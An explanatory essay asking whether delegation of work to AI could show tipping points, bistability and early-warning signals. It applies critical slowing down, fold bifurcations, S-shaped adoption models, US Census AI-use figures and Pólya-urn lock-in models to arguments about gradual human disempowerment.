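# Increasing Returns, Adoption Thresholds and Bistability in Delegation to AI

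## What does slowing down before a tipping point require?

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do tasks or make decisions that people in an organization used to handle. A company might let AI pick its suppliers or screen its job applicants, and a government might let it draft legislation. Most of these steps are small, and the people who take them can usually give a good reason, but some researchers worry about their combined effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for instance, describes humanity-scale loss of control as a compounding build-up of local delegations, many of them rational for the people who made them.

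Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do mostly because they cannot run without people. Deliberate steering, through voting, striking and choosing what to buy, plays a smaller part. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems take over these roles, this dependence on people weakens even though nobody has seized power.

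In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition drives the process. A firm that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and states feel the same pressure from rival states. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so machines take over those skills sooner. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

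Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse and portray the public as passive. History suggests that people resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already bargained and struck over AI. Jedlička therefore expects paths that branch: lock-in in some places, reversal or open conflict in others, and different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union. Jedlička concedes that the critique does not specify the conditions under which each mechanism would decide the outcome, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

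The charge of one-sided feedback is only half fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do describe a stabilizing force, the dependence of institutions on people, but argue that AI dissolves it. They mostly leave out new resistance that the process itself provokes. The distinction matters for anyone hoping for a warning, because a system has a stable state only if something pushes it back after a disturbance. If every force pushes the same way, the system has no level to return to, so there is no recovery whose slowing could serve as a warning.

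Several authors hope for a warning before a tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues call for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops and ask where the tipping points lie, but they offer no model that contains one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that, for military systems, methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before its worse effects. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose watching measures of human skill for critical slowing down, the increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances that ecologists and climate scientists look for ahead of a collapse. They say that current evidence supports the rates of skill loss in their model but not its tipping point.

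Slowing down is appealing partly because an observer could in principle detect it without knowing how the system works, though they may need that knowledge to interpret it.

### Valleys, folds and recovery

The usual picture is a ball rolling in a hilly landscape. The ball's position represents the state of the system, such as the delegation share, the fraction of tasks or organizations for which AI has taken over a function. The bottom of a valley is a stable state, because the ball rolls back after a small push. A valley's basin of attraction is all the ground from which the ball rolls into it. The ridge between two valleys has an unstable balance point, called the saddle, where the slightest push sends the ball down one side or the other. A landscape with two valleys is bistable, which means that two stable states exist under the same outside conditions and which one the system is in depends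 on its history.

A driver is an outside condition that changes slowly, such as the price or quality of AI. As it changes, it can make one valley shallower and bring the ridge closer to the valley's bottom. At a particular value of the driver, called the fold, the valley bottom and the ridge meet and both vanish. The ball then rolls into whatever valley remains. Moving the driver back to just before the fold does not return the ball to its original valley. The ball stays in the new valley until that valley vanishes too, an effect called hysteresis.

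Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, use a classic model of a grazed pasture. Plants grow towards a ceiling, the carrying capacity, set here at 10, and animals eat them at a rate that levels off when food is plentiful. Heavier grazing at first thins the plants only gradually. When the maximum grazing rate reaches about 2.6, plant biomass drops from about 4.8 to about 0.4. To get the plants back, the farmer has to cut the maximum grazing rate below about 1.8, and biomass then jumps to about 7.7. Between 1.8 and 2.6, the pasture can be lush or nearly bare, depending on which state it was in before.

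Close to a fold, the details of pastures or firms stop mattering much, and the dynamics typically reduce to one short equation:

dx/dt = m − x²

x is the state of the system, measured from the level at which the fold occurs, and m is the margin left before the driver reaches the fold. While m is positive, the right-hand side is zero at two balance points, x = √m and x = −√m. The upper one is stable because x falls just above it, where x² exceeds m, and rises just below it, where x² is less than m. The lower one is unstable and corresponds to the ridge. When m reaches zero the two points merge, and when m is negative there is no balance point, so x keeps falling.

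The recovery rate comes from a small push. Put x = √m + e, where e is the size of the disturbance, and multiply out:

de/dt = m − (√m + e)² = −2√m·e − e²

For small e the last term is negligible, so the disturbance dies away exponentially at the rate 2√m. At m = 1 the rate is 2, and a disturbance halves in about 0.35 units of time. At m = 0.01 the rate is 0.2, and halving takes ten times as long. At the fold the rate is zero. The gap between the stable state and the ridge is also 2√m, so as m shrinks, the system recovers more slowly and a smaller disturbance can push it past the ridge.

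Because of the square root, a steady fall in m makes the recovery rate fall faster and faster. The rate has only halved when three quarters of the margin has gone, and the other half of its decline happens over the last quarter. An observer who extrapolated the early trend in a straight line would expect the fold too late.

### What an observer would see

The direct test for slowing down is to disturb the system slightly and time its return. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, point out that the disturbance can be small enough not to endanger the system. Nobody can run this test regularly on most natural systems, so they recommend using the disturbances that occur anyway.

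Suppose one random shock arrives per unit of time, and call the recovery rate k. Between shocks, any deviation from the stable state shrinks by the factor a = e^(−k). This factor is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next. If σ is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the readings settles at σ²/(1 − a²). In the fold example, a recovery rate of 2 gives an autocorrelation of 0.14 and a variance barely above σ². A rate of 0.2 gives an autocorrelation of 0.82 and a variance about three times σ². When recovery is slower, less of each shock has worn off by the next reading, so successive readings are more alike and the remaining effects of past shocks add up to a larger variance.

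Scheffer and colleagues illustrate both effects with the pasture equation, this time using it to model a harvested population. When the maximum harvest rate is 1, far from the fold, successive readings have a correlation of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.016. When it is 2.6, right beside the fold, the correlation is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.091. The calculation assumes that the shocks stay the same size. If σ grows, the variance grows too, even if the system has lost no stability, which is one reason to prefer autocorrelation or to look at both measures.

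The effect occurs outside simulations. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews laboratory experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria slowed down as they neared a collapse, and credits the clear results to ample sampling, replicates and controls. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues cut pieces off the propeller blades of small drones and recorded rotor speeds over 247 flights. One drone reliably lost control at around 30% damage. At 15% damage, when it still flew normally most of the time, a randomly chosen autocorrelation value exceeded one from undamaged flight with a probability of 0.76. At 10% damage the probability was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The method needed a record of undamaged flight for comparison and did not measure how far away the threshold was.

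Evidence on people and other living systems outside the laboratory is more mixed. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports slowing down in 88.2% of students before they gave up their studies. This hit rate alone does not show how often the same signal would appear in students who carry on. *Below the Surface* (2026), which borrows these ideas to study the resilience of science as a social system, warns of high false-alarm rates and frequent failure on real data. It adds that measuring a social system can change it, a difficulty that does not arise with lakes. In honey bee colonies, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found the signal of no practical use as a warning of collapse.

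### Slowing down without two stable states

A system can slow down without having two stable states or being about to jump between them. Kéfi and colleagues wrote their paper to make this point, because readers of this literature often take slowing down as a sign of both. By changing only the carrying capacity in the pasture equation, they turned a sudden collapse into a gentle decline. In all three versions below, the ungrazed pasture recovers from disturbances at a rate of 1. The last column, calculated from their equation, gives the lowest recovery rate the pasture reaches as grazing increases.

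| Carrying capacity | Response to heavier grazing | Two stable states? | Lowest recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sudden collapse | yes, at grazing rates from about 1.8 to 2.6 | 0 |
| 5.2 | steep but continuous decline | no, though only just | almost 0 |
| 2 | gradual decline | no | 0.5 |

The pasture in the bottom row never tips, and if the farmer eases off grazing, the plants recover along the same path they declined on. Yet the recovery rate still halves before it rises again, and variance and autocorrelation go up, though less steeply than in the other two cases. Noise in real data blurs the slope, so an analyst could easily mistake this dip for the approach to a fold.

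The recovery rate can also fall to zero in transitions that involve no jump between two stable states. In a transcritical bifurcation, a stable and an unstable balance point meet and swap stability, as when rising harvests drive a population smoothly down to extinction. In a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to regular oscillation. Both produce the same rise in variance and autocorrelation. Even the equation dx/dt = m − x² has only one stable state; a second appears only in a fuller model that describes where the system settles after the first disappears.

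Critical slowing down in the strict sense requires a stable state whose recovery rate falls continuously to zero as the driver changes. Bistability alone does not guarantee this, and the signal is the same whether or not a second stable state exists. In delegation, slow recovery, such as staff taking a long time to regain a skill after relying on AI, would show that something is losing stability or becoming more sensitive, but not that a sudden and hard-to-reverse handover is near.

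### Two stable states without slowing down

A system can also tip without slowing down first. In the fold equation with m fixed at 1, the stable state is at x = 1 and the ridge is at x = −1. A single shock that pushes x down by more than 2 carries the system over the ridge, and it never comes back. The recovery rate stays at 2 until the shock, so there is no trend to detect. Scheffer and colleagues list a sudden large external force among the ordinary causes of a shift. A driver that changes too fast for the system to keep up can cause a similar problem.

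Boettiger and colleagues draw three overlapping circles for rapid shifts, bifurcations (changes that make stable states appear or disappear, such as the fold) and slowing down. Most research on warning signs covers cases where all three occur together, but other cases are also well studied. In some model populations with chaotic dynamics, for example, variance falls as extinction approaches, so someone watching for rising variance could wrongly conclude that the risk was falling.

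A system can also approach a real collapse slowly without any warning in the data. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed this in fairly simple ecological models and traced it to the fact that, when several quantities interact, recovery slows only for one particular combination of them. If ordinary shocks hardly disturb that combination, or if the recorded quantity hardly reflects it, the usual indicators stay flat until the collapse. Identifying the combination requires detailed knowledge of the system's structure, which, they observe, researchers often gain only after the collapse. This removes much of the signal's original appeal, since it was supposed to work without a model.

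Irreversibility is also poor evidence of bistability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the practical ability to undo delegation matters more than the formal right to withdraw it. An organization may have the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI system but no workable alternative to it. Hysteresis could cause this, but so could a ratchet, a process that moves only one way because going back is ruled out or very costly. For example, the experts may have left, and rebuilding the department may cost more than anyone will pay. A ratchet doesn't require a second stable state or a fold, and it can advance step by step without any recovery rate falling.

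### Three questions for every mechanism

Economists, sociologists and modellers have proposed many mechanisms by which delegation to AI might feed on itself, from increasing returns and conformity to the loss of human skill. "Self-reinforcing" is too loose a description to settle whether any of them would give a warning. Three questions do more of the work:

1. Are there two stable states under the same outside conditions? If not, delegation may still rise quickly, but in the absence of a ratchet it should fall again when conditions go back to what they were.
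2. Does a slow driver remove one of those states? If both persist, only a shock or a deliberate push will move the system from one to the other.
3. Does the recovery rate fall on the way, in some quantity that an observer could actually measure?

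## Does an S-shaped adoption curve show a tipping point?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when few potential users remain. The simplest equation for such a curve has no tipping point in the middle, although the steep rise there can look like one because a minority practice becomes the normal one within a few years. Several quite different processes also produce nearly the same curve.

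### The logistic equation

Let x be the share of organizations that use AI for some function, and suppose that users win over non-users when the two come into contact. The pace of adoption then depends on how many there are of each:

dx/dt = r x(1 − x)

The constant r sets the speed. The balance points are x = 0 and x = 1, where the right-hand side is zero. Near zero, 1 − x is almost 1, so even a tiny group of users grows exponentially at rate r, which makes zero adoption unstable. Near full adoption, the share of holdouts, e = 1 − x, follows de/dt = −r e(1 − e), so a small e shrinks at rate r. Full adoption is therefore the only stable state, and the system approaches it from any starting share above zero.

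Growth is fastest at x = 1/2, but use rises both below and above that point. Suppose r is 1 per year and use has reached 50% when a scandal makes a tenth of the users quit, cutting the share to 45%. Use starts rising again at once and returns to 50% after about ten weeks, so the only lasting effect is that delay. If 50% were a tipping point, the same scandal would have sent use back towards zero.

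If r turned negative, say because AI had become worse than the old way of working, "no use" would become the stable balance point and the other would become unstable. The two are never stable together. Recovery slows down as r approaches zero from either side, so organizations that kept trying a technology and dropping it would keep it for longer and longer just before it took off. This is another case of slowing down without bistability, because use would fall back if r went negative again.

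### Adding advertisements

In the logistic equation nobody can be the first to adopt. Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products sell fixes this by adding influence from outside the group, such as advertising. In the notation of Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, it is:

dx/dt = (γ + λx)(1 − x)

Here γ is the rate at which a non-user adopts because of outside influence, and λx is the rate due to imitation, which grows with the number of users. Starting from nobody, the solution is:

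x(t) = (1 − e^(−(λ+γ)t)) / (1 + (λ/γ) e^(−(λ+γ)t))

With no imitation (λ = 0), growth is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so the curve is not S-shaped. With λ = 0.75 and γ = 0.0025, values that Young uses as an illustration, the curve is a clear S. Its growth peaks after about 7.6 units of time, when just under half the population has adopted.

Outside influence leaves even less room for a tipping point. Zero is no longer a balance point, because the share rises from there at rate γ. Full adoption is the only balance point left, and its recovery rate stays at λ + γ throughout.

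### The same curve with no influence between adopters

An S-curve can also appear when organizations ignore one another completely. Suppose each organization gets a certain value from AI and buys it once the price falls below that value. The share of users is then 1 − F(price), where F(v) is the fraction of organizations that value AI at v or less. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) points out that a steadily falling price produces an S-curve if these values follow a bell curve.

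For example, suppose organizations value an AI system at $50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The system costs $80,000 a year at first, and the price drops by $10,000 every year. The last column gives values from the logistic equation with r = 1.8 per year, timed to reach one half in the same year as adoption in this example.

| Year | Price | Share of users, no influence | Share of users, logistic equation |
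|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 | $70,000 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 2 | $60,000 | 15.9% | 14.2% |
| 3 | $50,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | $40,000 | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| 5 | $30,000 | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| 6 | $20,000 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The columns never differ by more than 1.7 percentage points, and a slightly different distribution of values would make them identical. In *Adoption Curves and Social Interactions*, Brock and Durlauf (2009) derive an exact logistic curve from firms that each pick the most profitable date to adopt and gain nothing from other firms' adoption. In the price example, r reflects how fast the price falls relative to how much organizations differ, not imitation.

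When a falling price drives adoption, use stops growing once the price stops falling. If the price stuck at $60,000 in year 2, use would stay at 16%, whereas imitation would carry it on to 100%. If the price went back up to $70,000 and organizations could cancel freely, use would return to 2%. Each price in this process has a single level of use, so there is no bistability. The middle of the curve is steep only because many organizations value AI at close to the average.

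### What the shape can reveal

Young looked for features of an adoption curve that hold however much the adopters differ. One useful measure is the relative pace, dx/dt divided by x(1 − x), which equals the constant r for the logistic equation.

Under contagion, which is the Bass model with a separate λ and γ for each adopter, the relative pace must fall continuously, because the most easily persuaded people adopt first and outside influence counts for less as the number of users grows. Growth also cannot speed up once half the population has adopted.

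Under social influence, each organization has an adoption threshold, the share of others who must have adopted before it does. If low thresholds are rare and somewhat higher ones more common, growth either slows from the start or speeds up faster than exponentially, and it can keep speeding up past the halfway mark. Adoption can also stall, as in one of Young's examples, where it stops at 50% because none of the remaining organizations has a low enough threshold. Of Young's three kinds of model, only this one can have two stable states.

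Under social learning, organizations wait until they have seen enough good results from earlier adopters. Adoption has to slow at the very beginning, because the initial optimists run out before much evidence has built up, but it may accelerate sharply later. This early slowdown need not happen when a technology's results arrive in batches, as with a new crop that farmers can judge only after the harvest.

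Young offers these patterns as a way to compare explanations when data on individual adopters are missing, and concedes that they cannot single one out. The falling-price model is especially hard to rule out because its curve depends on how the price moves and how values vary, so it could take almost any rising shape. Brock and Durlauf make the same objection to an earlier version of Young's test, arguing that suitable assumptions about productivity and profits can produce a wide variety of acceleration patterns even when firms don't influence one another. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, conclude that the typical curve fits both social learning and differences between adopters, and that telling them apart requires more information. A curve can therefore count against simple contagion, but it cannot establish on its own that adopters influence one another.

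Brock and Durlauf propose looking for jumps and reversals instead. In their model, more productive firms gain more from a technology, and every firm gains more when others have adopted it. If the second effect is strong, a less productive firm that adopts after many others may gain more than a more productive firm that adopts before them. Firms then no longer adopt in order from most to least productive, and a whole block of them adopts on the same date. If firms don't influence each other, a jump needs an outside cause. In 1936, for example, news of hybrid corn's high yields during a drought caused demand for the seed to surge.

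A reversal occurs when the group that ought to adopt earlier adopts later. Suppose that better-educated farmers also tend to be more able in ways that nobody has measured. If less-educated farmers nevertheless lead in adoption at some date, something other than each farmer's own advantage must be affecting their decisions. Jumps and reversals both require strong influence, so their absence does little to rule out weaker influence. Neither requires multiple equilibria, unlike the results in the pair's earlier work on choice under social pressure, so even a genuine jump would not demonstrate bistability.

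### How contagion among doctors disappeared

The classic evidence for contagion came from *Medical Innovation*, a 1966 book by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel that traced when doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline after its launch in November 1953. Van den Bulte and Lilien suspected that marketing explained the pattern. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, and its salespeople called on doctors everywhere. Doctors also had little reason to wait for colleagues' advice, since tetracycline resembled drugs they already used, had fewer side effects and showed results quickly.

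They reanalysed data on 121 of the doctors over 17 months. By the end, 105 had adopted the drug. For each doctor and month, they measured exposure to colleagues who already prescribed it. They considered two channels, direct contacts and colleagues in a similar position in the social network, and measured each in two ways. Contagion was statistically significant in all four models. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the greatest exposure as for those with none.

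Then they added advertising to the models. They counted advertising pages in three medical magazines and assumed that the effect faded by a quarter each month. Contagion was no longer statistically significant in any of the four models, and in two the estimate became negative. A model with advertising and no contagion fitted the data about as well as the models with both.

This undermines the evidence for contagion more than it shows that there was none. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, and for Lederle's advertisements its correlation with the exposure measures was about 0.7 to 0.8. Influences that rise together are hard to separate, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect of colleagues. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of physicians in Manhattan, did find contagion after controlling for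 time, individual salespeople and other marketing. It estimated the social multiplier, the extra effect of marketing that comes through other physicians, at about 11%.

AI poses the same problem. A new model or a price cut reaches all firms at about the same time, so their use can rise together even if they ignore one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien recall Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

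### What the figures on AI use show

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses with employees every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), which collects the results, the share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

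Other definitions give very different numbers:

- Counting employment instead of firms raises the share, because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when weighted by employment.
- Counting payments, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who need not be typical.
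- Asking executives, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia actively use AI.
- Asking individuals, the Real-Time Population Survey found about 41% using generative AI for work in November 2025, as Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

None of these numbers measures the delegation share. A firm counts as a user if just one employee asked a chatbot for help last week. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

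The Census series is the most useful one for judging the shape of the adoption curve, but the wording of its question has changed twice. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share reporting such use was around 9% by the middle of that year, according to a note by the Federal Reserve (2026). Joining this series to the next would show use nearly doubling within months, but the new wording could easily have created that jump. The wording changed again in October 2026, when the survey began to ask about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Willison (2026) gives all three versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

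That leaves 24 surveys with the same question. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so twelve-week averages cover the full rotation and smooth out some of the noise. The last column gives the relative pace, calculated from the change between one average and the next.

| Twelve weeks to | Average share using AI | Rise in percentage points | Relative pace, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
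| April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 | 0.51 |
| October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 | 0.64 |

Adoption sped up, and the relative pace also rose, although it should have fallen under contagion with fixed strengths. This is evidence against simple contagion, but it is weak because it rests on only three changes and single surveys are noisy. For example, the share fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February. The figures are consistent with social influence, or with social learning past its slow start. They are equally consistent with AI improving or getting cheaper faster than before and each firm deciding for itself.

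Firms' own forecasts do not establish whether AI adoption has a tipping point. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Six months later, the actual share was about 21% to 25%. Adoption was slightly faster than firms had expected, but no sudden cascade took them by surprise.

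The 24 surveys show no clear jump, but they show a possible reversal. In Willison's averages up to early October 2026, AI use was highest among firms with at least 250 employees (40.7%) and was mostly lower in smaller firms. However, firms with one to four employees were more likely to use AI (23.3%) than those with five to nine (21.1%). This would point to influence between firms only if the slightly larger firms also had more to gain from AI in ways the survey does not record. The smallest firms may include more consultants, designers and others whose work suits AI.

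The choice of explanation matters most for forecasting. The relative pace averaged about 0.5 per year over the whole period, and a logistic curve at that pace would take use past half of businesses around the end of 2028, even if AI stopped improving. If falling prices and better models are driving adoption, use would level off soon after those changes stopped.

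## Does lock-in from increasing returns create two stable states?

An option has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more attractive as more users choose it. This happens because users learn to get more out of the technology, suppliers use the revenue to improve it, and other companies make compatible products. Increasing returns can lead to lock-in, in which later choosers keep taking the leading option even if another would have been better. In the standard model, lock-in comes about without any stable state losing its stability, although the term sounds like it describes a system resting in a very stable state.

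### A lead that wanders until it sticks

W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considers two new technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them, the R-types, prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. All of them also gain from each earlier adopter of the same technology. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates the model with these values:

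| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 per earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 per earlier adopter of B |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 per earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 per earlier adopter of B |

At first, R-types take A and S-types take B. They arrive in random order, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. An adopter's own preference is worth 2, as much as 20 extra adopters. Once A is more than 20 ahead, S-types take A too, so every later adopter takes A. Likewise, if B gets more than 20 ahead, every later adopter takes B.

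If A and B start level, each is equally likely to win, and one locks in after about 440 adoptions on average. If A starts 10 adoptions ahead, its chance of winning is about 74%. If S-types cared twice as much about popularity, they would choose A once B was just over 10 adoptions behind, and A would win about two times out of three from a level start.

Arthur (1983) pointed out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When A is 100 ahead, an S-type gets 8 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 5 for B would not change its choice, and every new adopter of A widens the gap. Lock-in also requires the benefits of popularity to grow large enough. If they stopped growing at 1.5 in this example, every S-type would still choose B, and the technologies would share the market.

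Before lock-in, nothing pushes the lead back towards zero. If luck gives A five extra adopters, its lead stays five higher on average until one side wins. There is therefore no recovery whose speed could be measured, and no slowly changing condition drives the system towards lock-in. An observer who knew where the barriers were could see that a lead of 15 was close to a barrier, but the lead's response to disturbances would give no warning.

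### When nothing pulls a market share back

A more general version replaces the two types with a single function. Let x be A's share after n adoptions, and f(x) the probability that the next adopter picks A. On average, the next adoption changes the share by:

(f(x) − x)/(n + 1)

The balance points are the shares where f(x) = x. Mori and Hisakado (2015) explain in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* that a balance point is stable if the slope f' at that point is less than 1, and unstable if it is greater than 1. When the slope is below 1 and the share rises slightly above the balance point, the next adopter's chance of picking A is lower than the current share, so the share tends to fall back.

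Mathematicians describe this process as drawing balls from an urn. In the classic version, named after George Pólya, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of adding a red ball equals the current share of red balls, so f(x) = x and the average change in that share is zero, whatever its current value. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, use this urn to model competition between two firms. If each starts with one customer and the market grows by one customer at a time, every final division of the market is equally likely.

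The market share settles down because each new customer changes it less than the one before. With 60 customers against 40, the final share will typically be within about five percentage points of 60%, and with 6,000 against 4,000, within half a point. But if a shock moved the share to 55%, it would tend to stay near 55% rather than return to 60%, so a nearly frozen market share need not be a stable state.

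Whether one technology takes over depends on how strong increasing returns are compared with the differences between adopters. Suppose a technology with k adopters gains r × ln(k) in value, which grows without limit but more and more slowly. Suppose also that adopters' own preferences for A over B follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, with spread s. The probability that the next adopter picks A is then:

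f(x) = x^b / (x^b + (1 − x)^b), with b = r/s

If A has 60% of the market, the next adopter picks it with probability 69% when b is 2, 60% when b is 1 and 55% when b is one half. When b is above 1, one technology eventually takes the whole market. When b is exactly 1, the model is the classic Pólya urn. When b is below 1, the market ends up evenly divided whatever its early history, even though returns never stop increasing. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) generalizes this result, with monopoly requiring feedback that grows clearly faster than the number of adopters.

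Bassanini and Dosi (1999) similarly show, in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, that unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for monopoly, because the outcome also depends on how much adopters differ. In an earlier paper, *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence* (1998), they add that markets approach monopoly faster than they approach stable sharing. Conditions therefore often change before a shared market settles, which would explain why stable sharing seems rare. Kattuman and Lewis, however, consider one dominant firm with several smaller rivals more common than outright monopoly.

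### Why old markets recover slowly

Two attracting shares appear when f is S-shaped and steep enough in the middle. Mori and Hisakado use this function:

f(x) = ½ [1 + tanh(J(2x − 1) + h)]

J measures how strongly adopters follow earlier choices, and h is A's advantage apart from its popularity. If J is 1.37 and h is zero, the attracting shares are about 10% and 90%, and the unstable share between them is 50%. At a share of 95%, for example, the next adopter picks A with a probability of 92%, so the share tends to fall back toward 90%. Early luck largely decides which attracting share the market approaches. The market is therefore bistable, but both stable states remain as long as f does not change, so nothing in this process corresponds to a fold, where one of them would disappear.

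Recovery slows down anyway. Each adoption shrinks a small disturbance e by about (1 − f')e/n, so e falls in proportion to n^−(1 − f'). At both attracting shares in this example, the slope is about 0.5, which makes e proportional to 1/√n. The disturbance halves only when total adoptions have quadrupled. If 1,000 organizations adopt every month, the wait depends on how many had adopted before the disturbance:

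| Total adoptions at the time of the disturbance | Time until the disturbance halves |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 25 years |

The valleys are equally deep in the first and last rows. Recovery takes longer in the last row because old choices still count and new ones have to outweigh them. In calendar time, the recovery rate equals (1 − f') times the growth rate of total adoptions. It stays constant while the total grows by a fixed percentage each year, and falls when that percentage falls, as it must towards the end of an S-curve. This slower recovery can make an ageing market look like one that is about to tip.

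An analyst who knows the number of adoptions can correct for this. If the market is only getting older, a disturbance halves each time total adoptions grow by a fixed factor. If f is changing and the state is losing stability, that factor increases. For a disturbance to halve, total adoptions must grow 32-fold when the slope is 0.8 and about a thousandfold when it is 0.9.

Variance can also help distinguish an ageing urn from a system near a fold. In an ageing urn, successive readings of the market share become more alike, but random fluctuations shrink because each new choice changes the share less, whereas near a fold they grow. Variance is less useful when a scandal or a government contract sways thousands of organizations at once, since such shocks need not shrink as the market grows.

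The change from one stable share to two is hard to detect, even with perfect records. Nakayama and Mori (2020), in *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn*, calculated how strongly the first choice still affected the latest one. Near the critical point, this influence fades so slowly that a million choices were not enough to locate the transition.

### How replacement creates a fold

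In the urn, choices are permanent, so A's share would not jump suddenly even if a change in f removed the lower attracting share. For A's share to rise from 24% to 50%, the total number of adoptions would have to grow by about half, even if every new adopter picked A.

Real organizations replace their software. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) includes an urn with limited memory, from which added balls disappear after a fixed number of draws. An even simpler version has a fixed group of organizations that each reconsider once a year on average and then pick A with probability f(x). With time in years:

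dx/dt = f(x) − x

The recovery rate is now 1 − f', and the age of the market no longer matters. Now let h rise slowly, for example because A keeps getting better or cheaper. With J still at 1.37, the lower stable state changes as follows:

| A's advantage, h | Lower stable share | Ridge | Time until a disturbance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 1.4 years |
| 0.05 | 12% | 43% | 1.7 years |
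| 0.10 | 16% | 35% | 2.5 years |
| 0.13 | 20% | 28% | 6 years |
| 0.136 | 24% | 24% | never, at this rate |

At the last value, the stable share and the ridge meet in a true fold, and close to it the equation reduces to the fold equation given earlier. A slightly larger advantage makes A's share jump to about 93%. Because of hysteresis, h then has to fall below −0.136 before A loses its dominance.

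In this version, increasing returns produce two stable states. A driver can remove one of them, and recovery slows before it does. But if J were 1 or less, there would be only one stable share at any value of h, and A's share would rise without a jump. Longer contracts could also give a false alarm. If organizations reconsidered every two years instead of every year, all recovery times would double with no loss of stability.

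Economists have built folds into models of technological change. *A Discontinuity Model of Technological Change* (Heinrich, 2015) combines a fold with a simulation of individual adopters. Heinrich notes that models with folds largely fell out of use after critics complained that they had no foundation in individual behaviour.

### The dispute over keyboards and railways

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. As Puffert recounts, Paul David argued in 1985 that it won partly by chance, because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and people learned to type on the machines that offices had. According to David, this kept out a better keyboard, the Dvorak of the 1930s.

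Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority came from dubious experiments. They cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, too little to justify retraining. Puffert observes that they did not answer David's point about typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have offered their own training, but did not show that manufacturers did so when QWERTY became dominant. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) reports Neil Kay's more recent argument that QWERTY was the better design from the start and would win again if history were rerun.

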